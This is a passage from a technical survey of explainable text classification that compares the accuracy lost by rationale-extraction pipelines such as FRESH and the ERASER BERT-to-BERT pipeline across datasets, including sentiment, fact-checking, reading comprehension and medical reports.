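3. Run the full-text model on the masked text and measure how far its output probabilities have moved from those for the intact text.
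4. Keep the k with the largest change.

Their usual measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If y is the output for the intact text, y′ the output for the masked text and m the average of the two, it is

JSD = ½ KL(y ‖ m) + ½ KL(y′ ‖ m)

where KL(y ‖ m) sums y ln(y/m) over the labels. The simple drop in the predicted label's probability worked about as well. As an invented example, suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95, and masking one, two, three and four words lowers it to 0.85, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.45. The largest drop comes at three words, so the rationale has three. The fourth word evidently supported the other label.

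Checking every k requires running the model many times, so Chrysostomou and Aletras checked k in steps of 2% of the text. On MultiRC, this cut the time per text from about 3.1 seconds to 0.5 for top-k rationales, with little effect on the results. They also tried stopping as soon as the change levelled off, but this often ended the search too early on long texts.

With N set to the lengths from FRESH, the average rationale shrank from 20% to about 16% of the text on SST and AG News, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on the Evidence Inference abstracts. The shorter rationales were more comprehensive in most cases but usually somewhat less sufficient. As with the choice of scorer, the gain in comprehensiveness follows largely from the method's design.

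With this method, the builder still has to set a limit on rationale length, and the chosen lengths largely follow that limit. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled the limit, N, the average top-k rationale roughly doubled too, to 33% on AG News, 29% on MultiRC and 15% on Evidence Inference.

Here too, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the rationales only on the original full-text model, not on a retrained predictor. They left out select-then-predict systems because they wanted to explain an existing model. The lower sufficiency gives some reason to doubt that varying the rationale length would reduce a pipeline's loss of accuracy. A predictor needs words that are enough to determine the label, and these may differ from the words whose removal most changes another model's output.

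### Finding the shortest acceptable length

The dependable way to choose a rationale length is to train predictors at several lengths and compare how much accuracy each one loses. With FRESH, this takes fairly little computation because one support model supplies the scores for all of them.

The builder first decides how many points of accuracy loss are acceptable for the application. Setting this limit in advance keeps the builder from relaxing it if the results are disappointing. The builder then trains a full-text model and one predictor per candidate length, each with several random seeds, and plots the average accuracy loss relative to the full-text model at each length on development data. The builder uses the shortest length whose average loss is within the limit.

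The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. They assume a full-text score of 90.0 and five runs at each length.

| Rationale length | Predictor's score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.0 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 85.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 88.4 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 89.1 | 0.9 |

A builder who can tolerate a two-point loss in accuracy would keep 20% of the text. The loss is slightly larger at 30%, but that is no reason to reject 20%. If the builder can tolerate only a one-point loss, they would have to keep half of the text, which may be too much for a useful explanation.

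Another length between 10% and 20%, where the curve is steep, is worth testing. If a predictor at 15% scores 87.3, it loses 2.7 points, and 20% remains the shortest acceptable length among those tested.

Random variation matters when the measured drop in accuracy is close to the limit. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 0.7 × √(2/5), or about 0.44, so the true drop with 20% of the text kept could easily be above two points. Using 20 runs for both the predictor and the full-text model would halve the standard error to 0.22.

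The builder then measures the chosen pipeline once on the test set, where the loss in accuracy will often be a little larger. If the loss is 2.1 points, that is the figure to report, and picking another length after seeing it would invalidate the test.

The same plot can include rules other than a plain percentage. For a collection with many short texts, "20% of the words, but at least five" is a reasonable rule to try, because it would have kept "incredibly dull" together.

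People who read the rationales may need more text than the predictor does. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people judged the sentiment of documents from machine-selected rationales of different lengths. With very short rationales, they did no better than with randomly masked text. A builder can check the chosen length in a similar way with a few dozen texts, and move to the next length up if readers can't tell what the label should be.

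## How the price differs between tasks

A rationale length that suits one task can be far too short for another, so the accuracy loss measured on film reviews is a poor guide to the loss on reading comprehension questions or medical records. Two sets of experiments allow a comparison across tasks: the original test of FRESH on five datasets, and the ERASER benchmark, where the pipeline learned from evidence that people had marked.

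### The original FRESH experiment

Jain et al. trained four versions of FRESH on each dataset, combining attention or gradient scores with top-k or contiguous rationales. They also trained a full-text model and the joint designs of Lei et al. and Bastings et al. They ran every system with five random seeds and averaged the macro F1 on the test set.

All the rationalised systems had the same length limit on a given dataset. The joint models tended to select everything or nothing, so the researchers trimmed their rationales to the limit at test time. A predictor trained on nearly whole texts then had to classify a fragment, which probably explains some of the joint models' low scores.

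The table gives each joint design's better result of the two rationale shapes. Prices are in points.

| Dataset (text kept) | Full text | Best FRESH | Price | Winning version | Worst FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9 | Attention, either shape | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 3 | Attention, top-k | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
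| Evidence Inference abstracts (10%) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 5 | Attention, contiguous | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Movies (30%) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1 | Tie: gradients, contiguous; attention, top-k | 0.93 | 0.87 | – |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1 | Gradients, contiguous | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The AG News entry for Bastings and colleagues' design contains an error. Its score of 0.77 is listed as the average of five runs ranging from 0.18 to 0.78, but five runs with that range can average at most 0.66. The design does worse than FRESH either way.

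Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH performs "nearly as well" as the full-text model using 10 to 30% of the text. That is fair for Movies, but not for SST. The two SST classes are equally common, so F1 is close to accuracy, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.81 means the share of wrong answers nearly doubles, from about 10% to 19%, or roughly 160 extra mistakes on the 1,821 test sentences. Even the three-point drop on AG News increases the number of mistakes by about half, because the full-text model makes so few.

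The relative loss in accuracy gives a similar ranking, with 16% on SST, 9% on Evidence Inference, 4% on AG News, 3% on MultiRC and 2% on Movies.

Part of the nine-point loss on SST came from choosing the wrong words, not just from cutting sentences to three words. Lei and colleagues' design was erratic on SST, but its best run reached 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the best FRESH run. The scaled attention scores described earlier cut the loss to 2.4 points. Part of the loss on AG News also came from choosing the wrong words, since the joint design beat FRESH there by a point on average.

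### The pipeline trained on marked evidence

DeYoung and colleagues tested their BERT-to-BERT pipeline on all seven ERASER datasets. The table compares it with a model that reads the full input. Scores are macro F1, except for CoS-E, which uses accuracy. The last column gives the word-level F1 between the pipeline's selected words and the marked ones.

| Dataset | Full input | BERT-to-BERT | Price in points | Joint design of Lei and colleagues, trained with marks | Agreement with marked words |
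|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.733 | 22.7 | 0.917 | 0.701 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.344 | 14.3 | 0.477 | 0.519 |
| Movies | 0.970 | 0.860 | 11.0 | 0.914 | 0.145 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.633 | 2.2 | 0.655 | 0.412 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.877 | −0.7 | 0.719 | 0.812 |

These estimates of lost accuracy are rougher than those for FRESH because the full-input model and the pipeline have different architectures. The full-input model puts a bidirectional LSTM and an attention layer on top of BERT and trains only BERT's top two layers. The pipeline consists of two plain BERT networks trained with different settings, and DeYoung and colleagues mention no restriction on which of their layers they trained. These differences alone could explain the pipeline's small lead on FEVER.

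The joint design is closer to a fair comparison, because its predictor is essentially the same network as the full-input model. Compared with that model, it loses 4.3 points on e-SNLI, 1.0 on CoS-E, 5.6 on Movies and none on MultiRC. However, it set its own rationale length and may have kept much more text than the pipeline did. On FEVER it used GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so its low score there is mostly due to a weaker encoder.

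The same problem rules out any comparison on BoolQ and Evidence Inference. Their texts are thousands of tokens long, and DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on them, so the full-input model used GloVe. It scored 0.471 on BoolQ and 0.429 on Evidence Inference, while the pipeline scored 0.544 and 0.708. The 28-point gap on Evidence Inference is therefore not evidence that discarding most of a clinical article improves accuracy.

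Even on a single dataset, the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the pipeline. On Movies, FRESH lost one point and BERT-to-BERT lost eleven. Any explanation of why the loss varies between tasks has to allow for such differences between pipelines.

### Where the evidence lies

Much of the variation makes sense once the tasks are sorted by how the evidence for a label is laid out in the text.

- Where a long text repeats its evidence, almost any sizeable extract should contain some of it, and cutting should be cheap.
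- Where one sentence holds the evidence, cutting should cost nothing if the selector finds that sentence and a great deal if it doesn't.
- Where the answer depends on several sentences together, a short extract will often miss one of them.
- Where the label describes a relation between two short texts, each word may matter only because of a word in the other text, so there is little to spare.

The human rationale annotations in ERASER give a first idea of each dataset's layout. These figures come from dividing the published totals for the training sets.

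| Dataset | Marked passages per example | Average length of a passage in tokens | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 8.7 | 7.7 | 9% |
| MultiRC | 2.3 | 21.5 | 17% |
| FEVER | 1.5 | 31.3 | 20% |
| Evidence Inference (full articles) | 1.3 | 39.3 | 1% |
| e-SNLI | 2.2 | 1.8 | 27% |
| CoS-E | 1.0 | 7.4 | 27% |

The number of relevant passages doesn't show whether each one would be enough by itself. Any one of nine complaints in a film review is usually enough to show that the review is negative, but a MultiRC question with two supporting sentences usually requires both, because the dataset's questions are designed to depend on several sentences.

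### Repeated evidence: Movies and AG News

The choice of selector mattered little on Movies, as expected if reviews repeat their verdicts. All four versions of FRESH scored 0.93 or 0.94 there, while on SST their scores differed by up to 13 points. The readers classified 84% of reviews correctly from random unbroken extracts, but only 65% when the same number of words was picked individually at random. Reviews evidently repeat their evidence in phrases and sentences, and much of it is lost when words are picked individually.

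The 11-point loss of the BERT-to-BERT pipeline seems to contradict this, but as noted earlier, that pipeline may have kept too little text. Many reviews contain a few sentences that go against the verdict. A 230-word extract will usually include enough other sentences to outweigh them, but a short extract may contain only sentences that go against the verdict. So even when a review repeats its verdict, text can be cut with little loss of accuracy only down to a certain length. The test set also has only 200 reviews, so the pipeline's score of 0.860 has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

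AG News items average only 30 tokens, but they repeat their evidence too. A report on a football match might contain "coach", "season", "striker" and "defeat", and any one of them points to sports. That would explain why keeping six words lowered performance by three points on AG News, while keeping three or four words of an SST sentence lowered it by nine. The choice of scorer still mattered, since the worst version of FRESH lost nine points on AG News.

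### Evidence in one place: FEVER, Evidence Inference and SST

In FEVER, a single source sentence often settles whether a claim is true. The BERT-to-BERT selector was very good at finding that sentence (its agreement with the marked words was 0.812), and the pipeline lost no accuracy. When Paranjape and colleagues trained a selector on FEVER without marked evidence, the loss was 4.8 points, as expected if the loss depends on whether the selector finds the right sentence.

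*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares fact-checking systems on small evidence stores, selected with the help of the annotations, and on full stores, where the reference evidence is harder to recover. The harder search did not lead to many more wrong verdicts. Among 66 FEVER claims that have evidence, a system with a single round of retrieval judged 57 correctly with the small store and 56 with the full one. On 62 claims from FEVER 2.0, it judged 44 correctly with the small store and 45 with the full one. Other passages may have served equally well, or the model may have already learned the facts, which are mostly in Wikipedia.

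The abstracts in Evidence Inference fit the explanation better. Usually only the sentence reporting the result matters, and a 10% rationale has about 35 tokens, close to the length of one marked passage. An unbroken span should therefore work better than scattered words, and it did with both scorers, by two points for attention and five for gradients. Results on this dataset may also vary widely across seeds because a slightly different ranking can move the span off the result sentence.

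The evidence in the full articles is spread over more passages than the original annotators marked. DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals to mark everything relevant in a sample of articles. For the sample's 101 validation questions, the professionals found 504 passages, or about five per question, compared with 1.3 per question in the original annotations. An abstract has less room to repeat evidence.

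*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses a version of SST with rationales derived from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. These rationales cover 46% of the words on average. If Jain and colleagues had had them, their own rule would have set the rationale length for SST at 50%, not 20%. So the length limit they used for SST was much tighter, relative to the amount of evidence, than the one they used for Movies.

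But the tight 20% budget can't account for most of the nine-point loss, because scaled attention lost only 2.4 points with the same budget. Phrase ratings mark every word of a phrase like "the greatest family-oriented", while a predictor may need only "greatest". For most SST sentences, a few words contain enough evidence, and the difficulty is choosing them.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) examined language models that label a document and quote the supporting evidence. Wrong labels were more often associated with quoting confounding evidence than with missing key evidence. When the models did miss evidence, the document usually contained other evidence for the same point. These models had access to the whole document, so they could recover from a bad quotation. A pipeline's predictor receives only the selected text and can't recover this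 way, so a misleading sentence probably harms it more.

### Spread-out evidence and the hidden loss on MultiRC

On MultiRC, FRESH lost only one point and BERT-to-BERT only 2.2. These losses are small for a task whose questions can depend on sentences that are far apart. Suppose a passage says that Anna gave her key to Tom, and four sentences later that Tom locked the shop with it. A question about whose key locked the shop needs both sentences, and an unbroken span covering 20% of the passage may not include both.

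The results for human readers suggest that the small drop in the predictor's score is misleading, because the extracts had lost much of the evidence. In Jain and colleagues' test, people judged 87% of the proposed answers correctly from the marked evidence, compared with 69% from FRESH's contiguous extracts and 65% from random ones. FRESH's four-point improvement over random extracts was less than a fifth of the 22-point improvement from the marked evidence, and with 100 test items, it could be chance.

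The score hardly fell because the full-text model made little use of the passage to begin with. Its macro F1 of 0.68 is low for a yes-or-no decision that readers with the right evidence make correctly 87% of the time. In the earlier comparison with gold rationales, a model improved by almost ten points when it received only the marked sentences. If a classifier already fails to connect two sentences in the full passage, its score doesn't drop when the selector removes one of them.

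The visible question also raises the score, because a trained network can learn to recognise answers that are implausible whatever the passage says. A result from ERASER seems to support this. The joint design, trained without marked evidence, scored 0.648 on MultiRC, against 0.655 for the full input, even though its selections had no overlap with the marked evidence. Taken literally, this means that the passage made little difference to the full-input model. But DeYoung and colleagues report that the selector's training broke down in this run, so the zero overlap may only mean that it produced no usable rationale. A question-only baseline would show how much the passage matters.

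Work on scientific articles suggests more clearly that cutting text hurts accuracy when the relevant information is spread out. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) had language models extract a study's hypothesis and the statistics that support it. For hypotheses, the average F1 rose from 0.39 with the full article to 0.43 with five retrieved passages and 0.49 with twenty. For the statistics, five passages gave worse results than the full article. An article usually states its hypothesis in a few places, while its statistics are scattered over results sections and tables. Because this task is extraction, the scores are not comparable with a classifier's.

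### Relations between two short texts: e-SNLI and CoS-E

An e-SNLI example might pair "A woman is asleep on a train" with "A woman is reading a newspaper". The sentences contradict each other because of "asleep" and "reading", so if the selector drops either word, the predictor cannot detect the contradiction. The survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* notes that with several inputs, it is unclear whether an explanation should cover all of them. Trimming both sentences is the stricter choice, but it risks removing the words that show how they are related.

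Missing words cannot be the main cause of the 22.7-point loss on e-SNLI, the largest in either experiment. The joint design scored 0.917 on the same task, 18 points above the pipeline, even though its selected words agreed with the marked ones about as well as the pipeline's did (0.692 against 0.701).

A more likely cause is how the pipeline was trained. Its predictor learned from human marks, where an unmarked first sentence reveals that a pair is neutral. On new pairs, the selector supplies the marks, and if it wrongly keeps even one word from the first sentence, a neutral pair looks like one of the other two classes. The joint design's predictor was trained on the selector's output, so it could learn to compensate for the selector's mistakes.

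The joint design's small loss may be an underestimate, since information about the label can leak from its selector to its predictor. The loss from cutting e-SNLI pairs down to rationales is probably between 4 and 23 points, and running FRESH on this dataset would narrow the range.

How much the unmarked words matter also depends on the model. Kamp and colleagues measured how much the confidence of four small transformers changed when the models received only the marked words, which make up 21% of their version of e-SNLI. BERT differed sharply from the other three on this dataset, although all four received the same words. The researchers did not retrain the models on the marked words, so their figures are not accuracy losses, but they are a reason not to treat the accuracy loss as a property of the task alone.

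CoS-E consists of commonsense questions with five possible answers each. In "Where would you hang a wet coat when you get home?", the word "wet" favours a hook in the hall over a wardrobe. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20, so the pipeline's fall from 0.487 to 0.344 removed half of the full-input model's margin over guessing. The joint design lost only one point, and its agreement with the marked words was only 0.331. As on MultiRC, a full-input model that gets more than half the answers wrong has little accuracy to lose. The evidence that cutting the input greatly reduces accuracy on tasks about relations between short texts is weaker than BERT-to-BERT's two large losses suggest.

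### Cancer pathology reports

One large study appears to show a steep loss of accuracy when classifiers see only short excerpts of medical records, even though the records are long and repetitive. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, trained classifiers to read pathology reports and identify the organ in which a cancer started, with 69 possible sites. Specialists had highlighted the words that supported the diagnosis. The highlighted passages averaged 13.6 words, about 4% of a report, and one in six had only one or two words.

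The researchers trained the same network on the highlighted rationales alone, on the complements (reports with the highlighted words removed), and on the full reports. The network was a transformer pretrained on clinical text, in a basic version and in one with an added attention mechanism for phrases. The table shows the results on 22,012 test reports.

| Model | Measure | Trained on rationales | Trained on complements | Trained on full reports |
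|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Accuracy | 0.801 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| Basic | Macro F1 | 0.437 | 0.553 | 0.567 |
| With phrase attention | Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| With phrase attention | Macro F1 | 0.426 | 0.579 | 0.597 |

Training on rationales gave the worst results, 8 to 12 points below training on full reports in accuracy and 13 to 17 in macro F1. However, these differences don't show how much accuracy a pipeline loses, because all the models were tested on full reports. A network trained on snippets of a dozen words had to process documents of about 550. FRESH avoids the reverse mismatch by retraining. A predictor that also received rationales at test time might have done much better, but the study did not try this.

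On the complements, which leave out every occurrence of the words that specialists considered decisive, one model's accuracy was 0.4 points lower than on the full reports and the other's was no lower. Pathology reports must therefore contain plenty of other clues to the site, such as the procedure, the specimen and the patient's history. This is consistent with repeated evidence, although some of these clues may be accidental regularities that a doctor would not accept as reasons. Macro F1 fell more, by 1.4 and 1.8 points, so the highlighted words seem to matter most for rare cancers, where a network has few examples to learn other clues from.

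The training reports are also probably harder than average, because specialists highlighted evidence when they disagreed with an automatic system's first choice of diagnosis.

Clinical notes are similarly repetitive. *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025) uses notes annotated with evidence for medical billing codes. Annotators found roughly three times as much evidence when they marked all of it as when they marked only enough to justify the code. Gupta and colleagues' overdose pipeline, which passes on every sentence that mentions a relevant feature, lost between 0.1 and 3.3 points. For medical records, a rationale that collects evidence from across the document is likely to reduce accuracy much less than one highlighted phrase.

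### Fact-checking and court decisions

Checking a claim about numbers can require several figures from different places. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) classified such claims as true, false or conflicting. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on either a full document retrieved for the claim or the three retrieved sentences closest to the claim in meaning. The table gives macro F1 with and without fine-tuning.

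| Model | Evidence | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | Full document | 0.945 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | Three sentences | 0.660 | 0.43 |
| Prompted LLaMA | Full document | 0.609 | 0.40 |
| Prompted LLaMA | Three sentences | 0.443 | 0.40 |

Selection lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 28.5 points on the validation claims but did not lower it on the test claims. The full-document validation score of 0.945 is doubtful, because the three class scores behind it average 0.884, which would make the loss about 22 points. Anik and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may have overfitted. But the prompted model, which had no training on these claims, also did better with full documents only on the validation set. The validation documents probably contained something that the test documents lacked. They came from searches based on fact-checking reports, so they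 may have included fact-checkers' verdicts. If so, the drop on the validation claims came from losing those verdicts rather than evidence.

The experiment is also not a strict pipeline comparison, because the three sentences could come from several documents, while the full-text model received only the top-ranked document. And the test scores are so low that they could not fall much further, as with MultiRC.

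Court decisions can have labels that no single passage supports. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) classifies Czech decisions by whether their reasoning is formalistic, meaning that it sticks closely to the wording of the law. A short extract should be a poor basis for this judgment, which concerns the whole decision. Its pipeline filters out irrelevant passages, identifies the type of each remaining argument, and gives the final classifier features that mainly describe how common each type is. The pipeline scored 83.8%, against 82.2% for the best model that classified decisions directly. It scored 83.2% without the filter, so most of the small gain came from counting arguments rather than removing text.

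This design avoids the usual problem with spread-out evidence by condensing the evidence instead of selecting it from one place. However, the final classifier never reads the passages, so a reader can check which arguments the system counted but can't treat their wording as the basis of the label.

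## Ways to reduce the price

A better scorer reduces FRESH's accuracy loss without changes to the rest of the pipeline. If that is not enough, builders can pay people to mark evidence, use rationales from a stronger model, or change how the system selects text. One recent design removes the pipeline's main restriction by giving the classifier the full input.

### Marking part of the evidence

Jain and colleagues trained FRESH's tagger with human marks for 0, 20, 50 and 100% of the training texts. The marks raised the predictor's score slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. The researchers also added marks to Lei and colleagues' joint design, through a loss term that penalises the selector for disagreeing with the annotators. That design improved considerably on Evidence Inference, where it had started well behind FRESH, but not on MultiRC.

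Paranjape and colleagues tried marks on a quarter of the training examples in their jointly trained system. They replaced the penalty on rationale length with a term for the marked sentences:

L = −log q(y | kept sentences) − γ Σⱼ m̂ⱼ log θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the probability of keeping sentence j, m̂ⱼ is 1 if annotators marked the sentence and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the weight of the marks. As printed, the new term rewards keeping marked sentences but does not penalise keeping unmarked ones. The model still keeps only a fixed share of sentences at test time, which limits the rationale's length.

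The table gives weighted F1 on the test sets. Agreement is the word-level F1 between the selected text and the human marks.

| Dataset | Full text | No marks | 25% marked | Remaining loss | Agreement, no marks | Agreement, 25% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 0.7 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
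| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Paranjape and colleagues conclude that the marks close the gap with the full-text model on most of the datasets, and they count FEVER, MultiRC and BoolQ as matches. The figures support a match only on FEVER and MultiRC. On BoolQ, the system was 0.4 points behind without the marks and 2.2 points with them. On Movies and Evidence Inference, most of the loss remained.

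Accuracy recovered on the two datasets where the annotators' marks greatly improved the selection. On Movies, a quarter of the training set is only 400 reviews, and the selection's agreement with the annotators barely changed. On Evidence Inference, the TF-IDF windows often lack the evidence, which marks cannot restore.

Some errors also come from the predictor. In one FEVER example, the claim is that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking, but the source text mentions forced labour. The system labelled the claim as supported, probably because "forced" and "unforced" look alike, and better selection would not correct that mistake.

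On Movies, selecting words instead of sentences helped far more than marks did. Without any marks, the word version scored 93.5 on Movies and 65.6 on MultiRC, compared with 84.0 and 62.1 for sentences. But it also used a different network, with an LSTM on top of BERT. A full-text classifier of that type might score higher too, so the accuracy loss may have shrunk by less than these gains suggest.

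Annotating a quarter of the training examples can still be a lot of work. In FEVER, a quarter is about 24,500 claims. Paranjape and colleagues found diminishing returns from annotating more than a quarter.

The same effort might be better used to label more texts. Metzner and colleagues compared the two options for their cancer classifiers, which read whole pathology reports. They started with 87,252 labelled reports and added either 96,679 highlighted passages or 96,679 more labelled reports as training examples.

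| Network | Measure | Original reports | With passages | With further reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.903 |
| Basic | Macro F1 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.611 |
| With phrase attention | Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| With phrase attention | Macro F1 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.625 |

Additional reports helped more in every comparison, so Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more documents when accuracy is the goal. The experiment matched the number of examples but not the hours of work, and it did not include a pipeline. Extra labels would probably improve a pipeline's predictor, but they would also improve the full-text model, so the difference in accuracy between the two might not shrink.

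Language models can mark the evidence more cheaply than people, as they did for Gupta and colleagues' overdose pipeline. With Llama as the predictor, that pipeline lost 1.8 points on reports for which experts had recorded the relevant features and 5.5 points on the others. Overdoses made up 82% of the first group of test reports but 39% of the second, so the missing expert records may not be the cause of the larger loss.

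### Classifying each sentence separately

Glockner and colleagues avoid the need for marks by having one BERT network classify each sentence separately. For a FEVER claim, the network receives the claim with each source sentence in turn. It also receives the claim by itself, because some claims can be judged from their wording.

For each sentence i, the network produces one number per label. The largest of these is the confidence cᵢ, and lᵢ is the usual classification loss for that sentence. Training minimises the weighted sum

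L = Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the sentence with the highest confidence. The weights have to add up to 1, or the network could lower the total without limit by giving every sentence a large negative confidence.

Suppose the correct label is "supported". Sentence A gets a score of 3 for "supported" and 0 for "refuted", and sentence B gets 0.5 and 1. Their confidences are 3 and 1, and their losses are 0.05 and 0.97. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the total loss is about 0.16, compared with 0.51 under equal weights. The network can therefore reduce its loss by assigning high confidence to sentences that lead to the right label and low confidence to the rest.

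On a new text, the system takes the label from the sentence with the most confident prediction and shows that sentence as the rationale. The same network selects and predicts, but it encodes each sentence separately, so the chosen sentence's vectors contain no information from the rest of the text.

The table shows macro F1, averaged over three seeds for all systems except the BERT-to-BERT pipeline, whose scores come from ERASER.

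| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT-to-BERT, with marks | Single sentence, no marks | Single sentence, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 87.7 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Movies | 90.1 | 86.0 | 53.3 | 85.6 |

Without any marked evidence, the method lost 0.1 points on FEVER and 2.1 on MultiRC. On Movies it lost almost 37 points, and its standard deviation across seeds was 14.

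The failure on Movies follows from the training method. FEVER sources contain evidence for a claim or against it, but not both, so the network only has to become less confident about irrelevant sentences. Film reviews weigh good points against bad ones. Glockner and colleagues quote a negative review that praises the actors, a subplot and the scenes between two characters before stating that "the film ultimately fails". Each sentence of praise looks positive on its own, but the review is labelled negative. The network must learn either to classify praise as negative or to be less confident about it, and both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. On the development set, it identified 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. Human marks recovered most of the loss because they identified the sentences that expressed the overall verdict.

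The small losses on the other two datasets need qualifying, because full-text BERT was not using much of the text either. Every MultiRC question in the training set needs at least two sentences, yet the three single-sentence models that Glockner and colleagues compared all solved the same 2,314 of the 4,848 test items. Full-text BERT scored 93.3 on those items and only 11.8 on the 641 that none of the three solved, so it apparently gained little from the other sentences.

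On FEVER, both kinds of model relied partly on the wording of the claims. Glockner and colleagues also tested them on 717 examples designed so that the wording gives no clue to the answer. Full-text BERT scored 64.5 and the single-sentence model 65.1, both about 25 points below their ordinary FEVER scores.

The method also needs a lot of memory, because all the sentences of a text must pass through BERT in the same training step. Encoding every pair of sentences would take too much computation, so the two-sentence version combines vectors that BERT computed separately. Without marks, that version hardly ever chose two sentences. A sentence can also be unclear on its own. A reader can't connect "Her first three marriages ended in divorce" to Joan Crawford without knowing who "her" refers to. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing the chosen sentence in its context, although the network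 did not have that context when it assigned the label.

### Learning from a stronger rationale model

Small networks lose more accuracy than large ones when their selector and predictor train together. Dai and Goebel reduce this loss through distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". Their teacher is itself a jointly trained rationale model, so the student can copy the teacher's choice of words as well as its labels. The student minimises

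L = 0.3 L(own) + 0.7 [0.5 Σₗ KL(tₗ ‖ sₗ) + τ² KL(T ‖ S)]

L(own) is the student's ordinary loss, which combines prediction error with a penalty for missing the target length. tₗ and sₗ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for keeping or dropping token l, and T and S are their probabilities for the labels.

The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. Suppose the teacher's raw score for keeping a word is 2 higher than its score for dropping it. Without the random noise that training adds, the probability of keeping the word is 0.60 at τ = 5 and almost 1 at τ = 0.1. The student therefore first learns roughly which words matter and later learns the exact selection.

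The models kept about 10% of the tokens on IMDB and about 15% of the patches on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (grouped into 20 classes). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Student | Full input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB | BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
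| CIFAR-10 | ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

On the film reviews, both students did better with a tenth of the text than full-text models of the same size. This comparison favours the students because the full-text models had no teacher, and ordinary distillation from a large full-text classifier might have improved them too. The students also lost little accuracy on text without a teacher, so there was little for one to recover. Images are a harder test, and there training with a teacher recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10 but left losses of about 10 and 13 points on CIFAR-100, where the teacher itself was weak.

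Most of the benefit comes from the teacher's rationales. On CIFAR-10, ViT Tiny reached 93.0% when trained to copy only the rationales, but 65.0% when trained to copy only the label probabilities, which is worse than having no teacher. Dai and Goebel also trained students with rationale models of the same size as teachers. This raised ViT Tiny from 79.7% to 82.0%, so steadier training explains only a small part of the improvement.

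One experiment suggests that distillation would also work for FRESH, which trains its components separately. Dai and Goebel removed the student's own loss from their method, so that the selector and the predictor each learned independently from the teacher. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.7% for ViT Small and 92.8% for ViT Tiny, 0.1 and 0.8 points below the full method. Dai and Goebel describe FRESH as similar to this special case, except that its selector learns from importance scores instead of a teacher's rationales. They did not repeat the experiment on text or run FRESH itself.

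A builder could try training a small tagger on the rationales of a large, accurate pipeline. This requires training the large pipeline first, and the small tagger is usually less accurate, so the method is useful mainly when the deployed system has to be small.

### Selecting passages without changing the score

Under certain conditions, a system can discard most of a text and still give exactly the same answer. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) uses this to classify documents of up to almost a million tokens. MIL stands for multiple instance learning, in which a collection counts as positive if at least one of its items is.

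MIL-BERT divides a document into overlapping windows, usually of 256 tokens, and encodes each one separately with RoBERTa. A final layer gives every window a score for every class. The document's score for a class is the highest score that any window receives for it:

F(c) = maxᵢ f(c, xᵢ)

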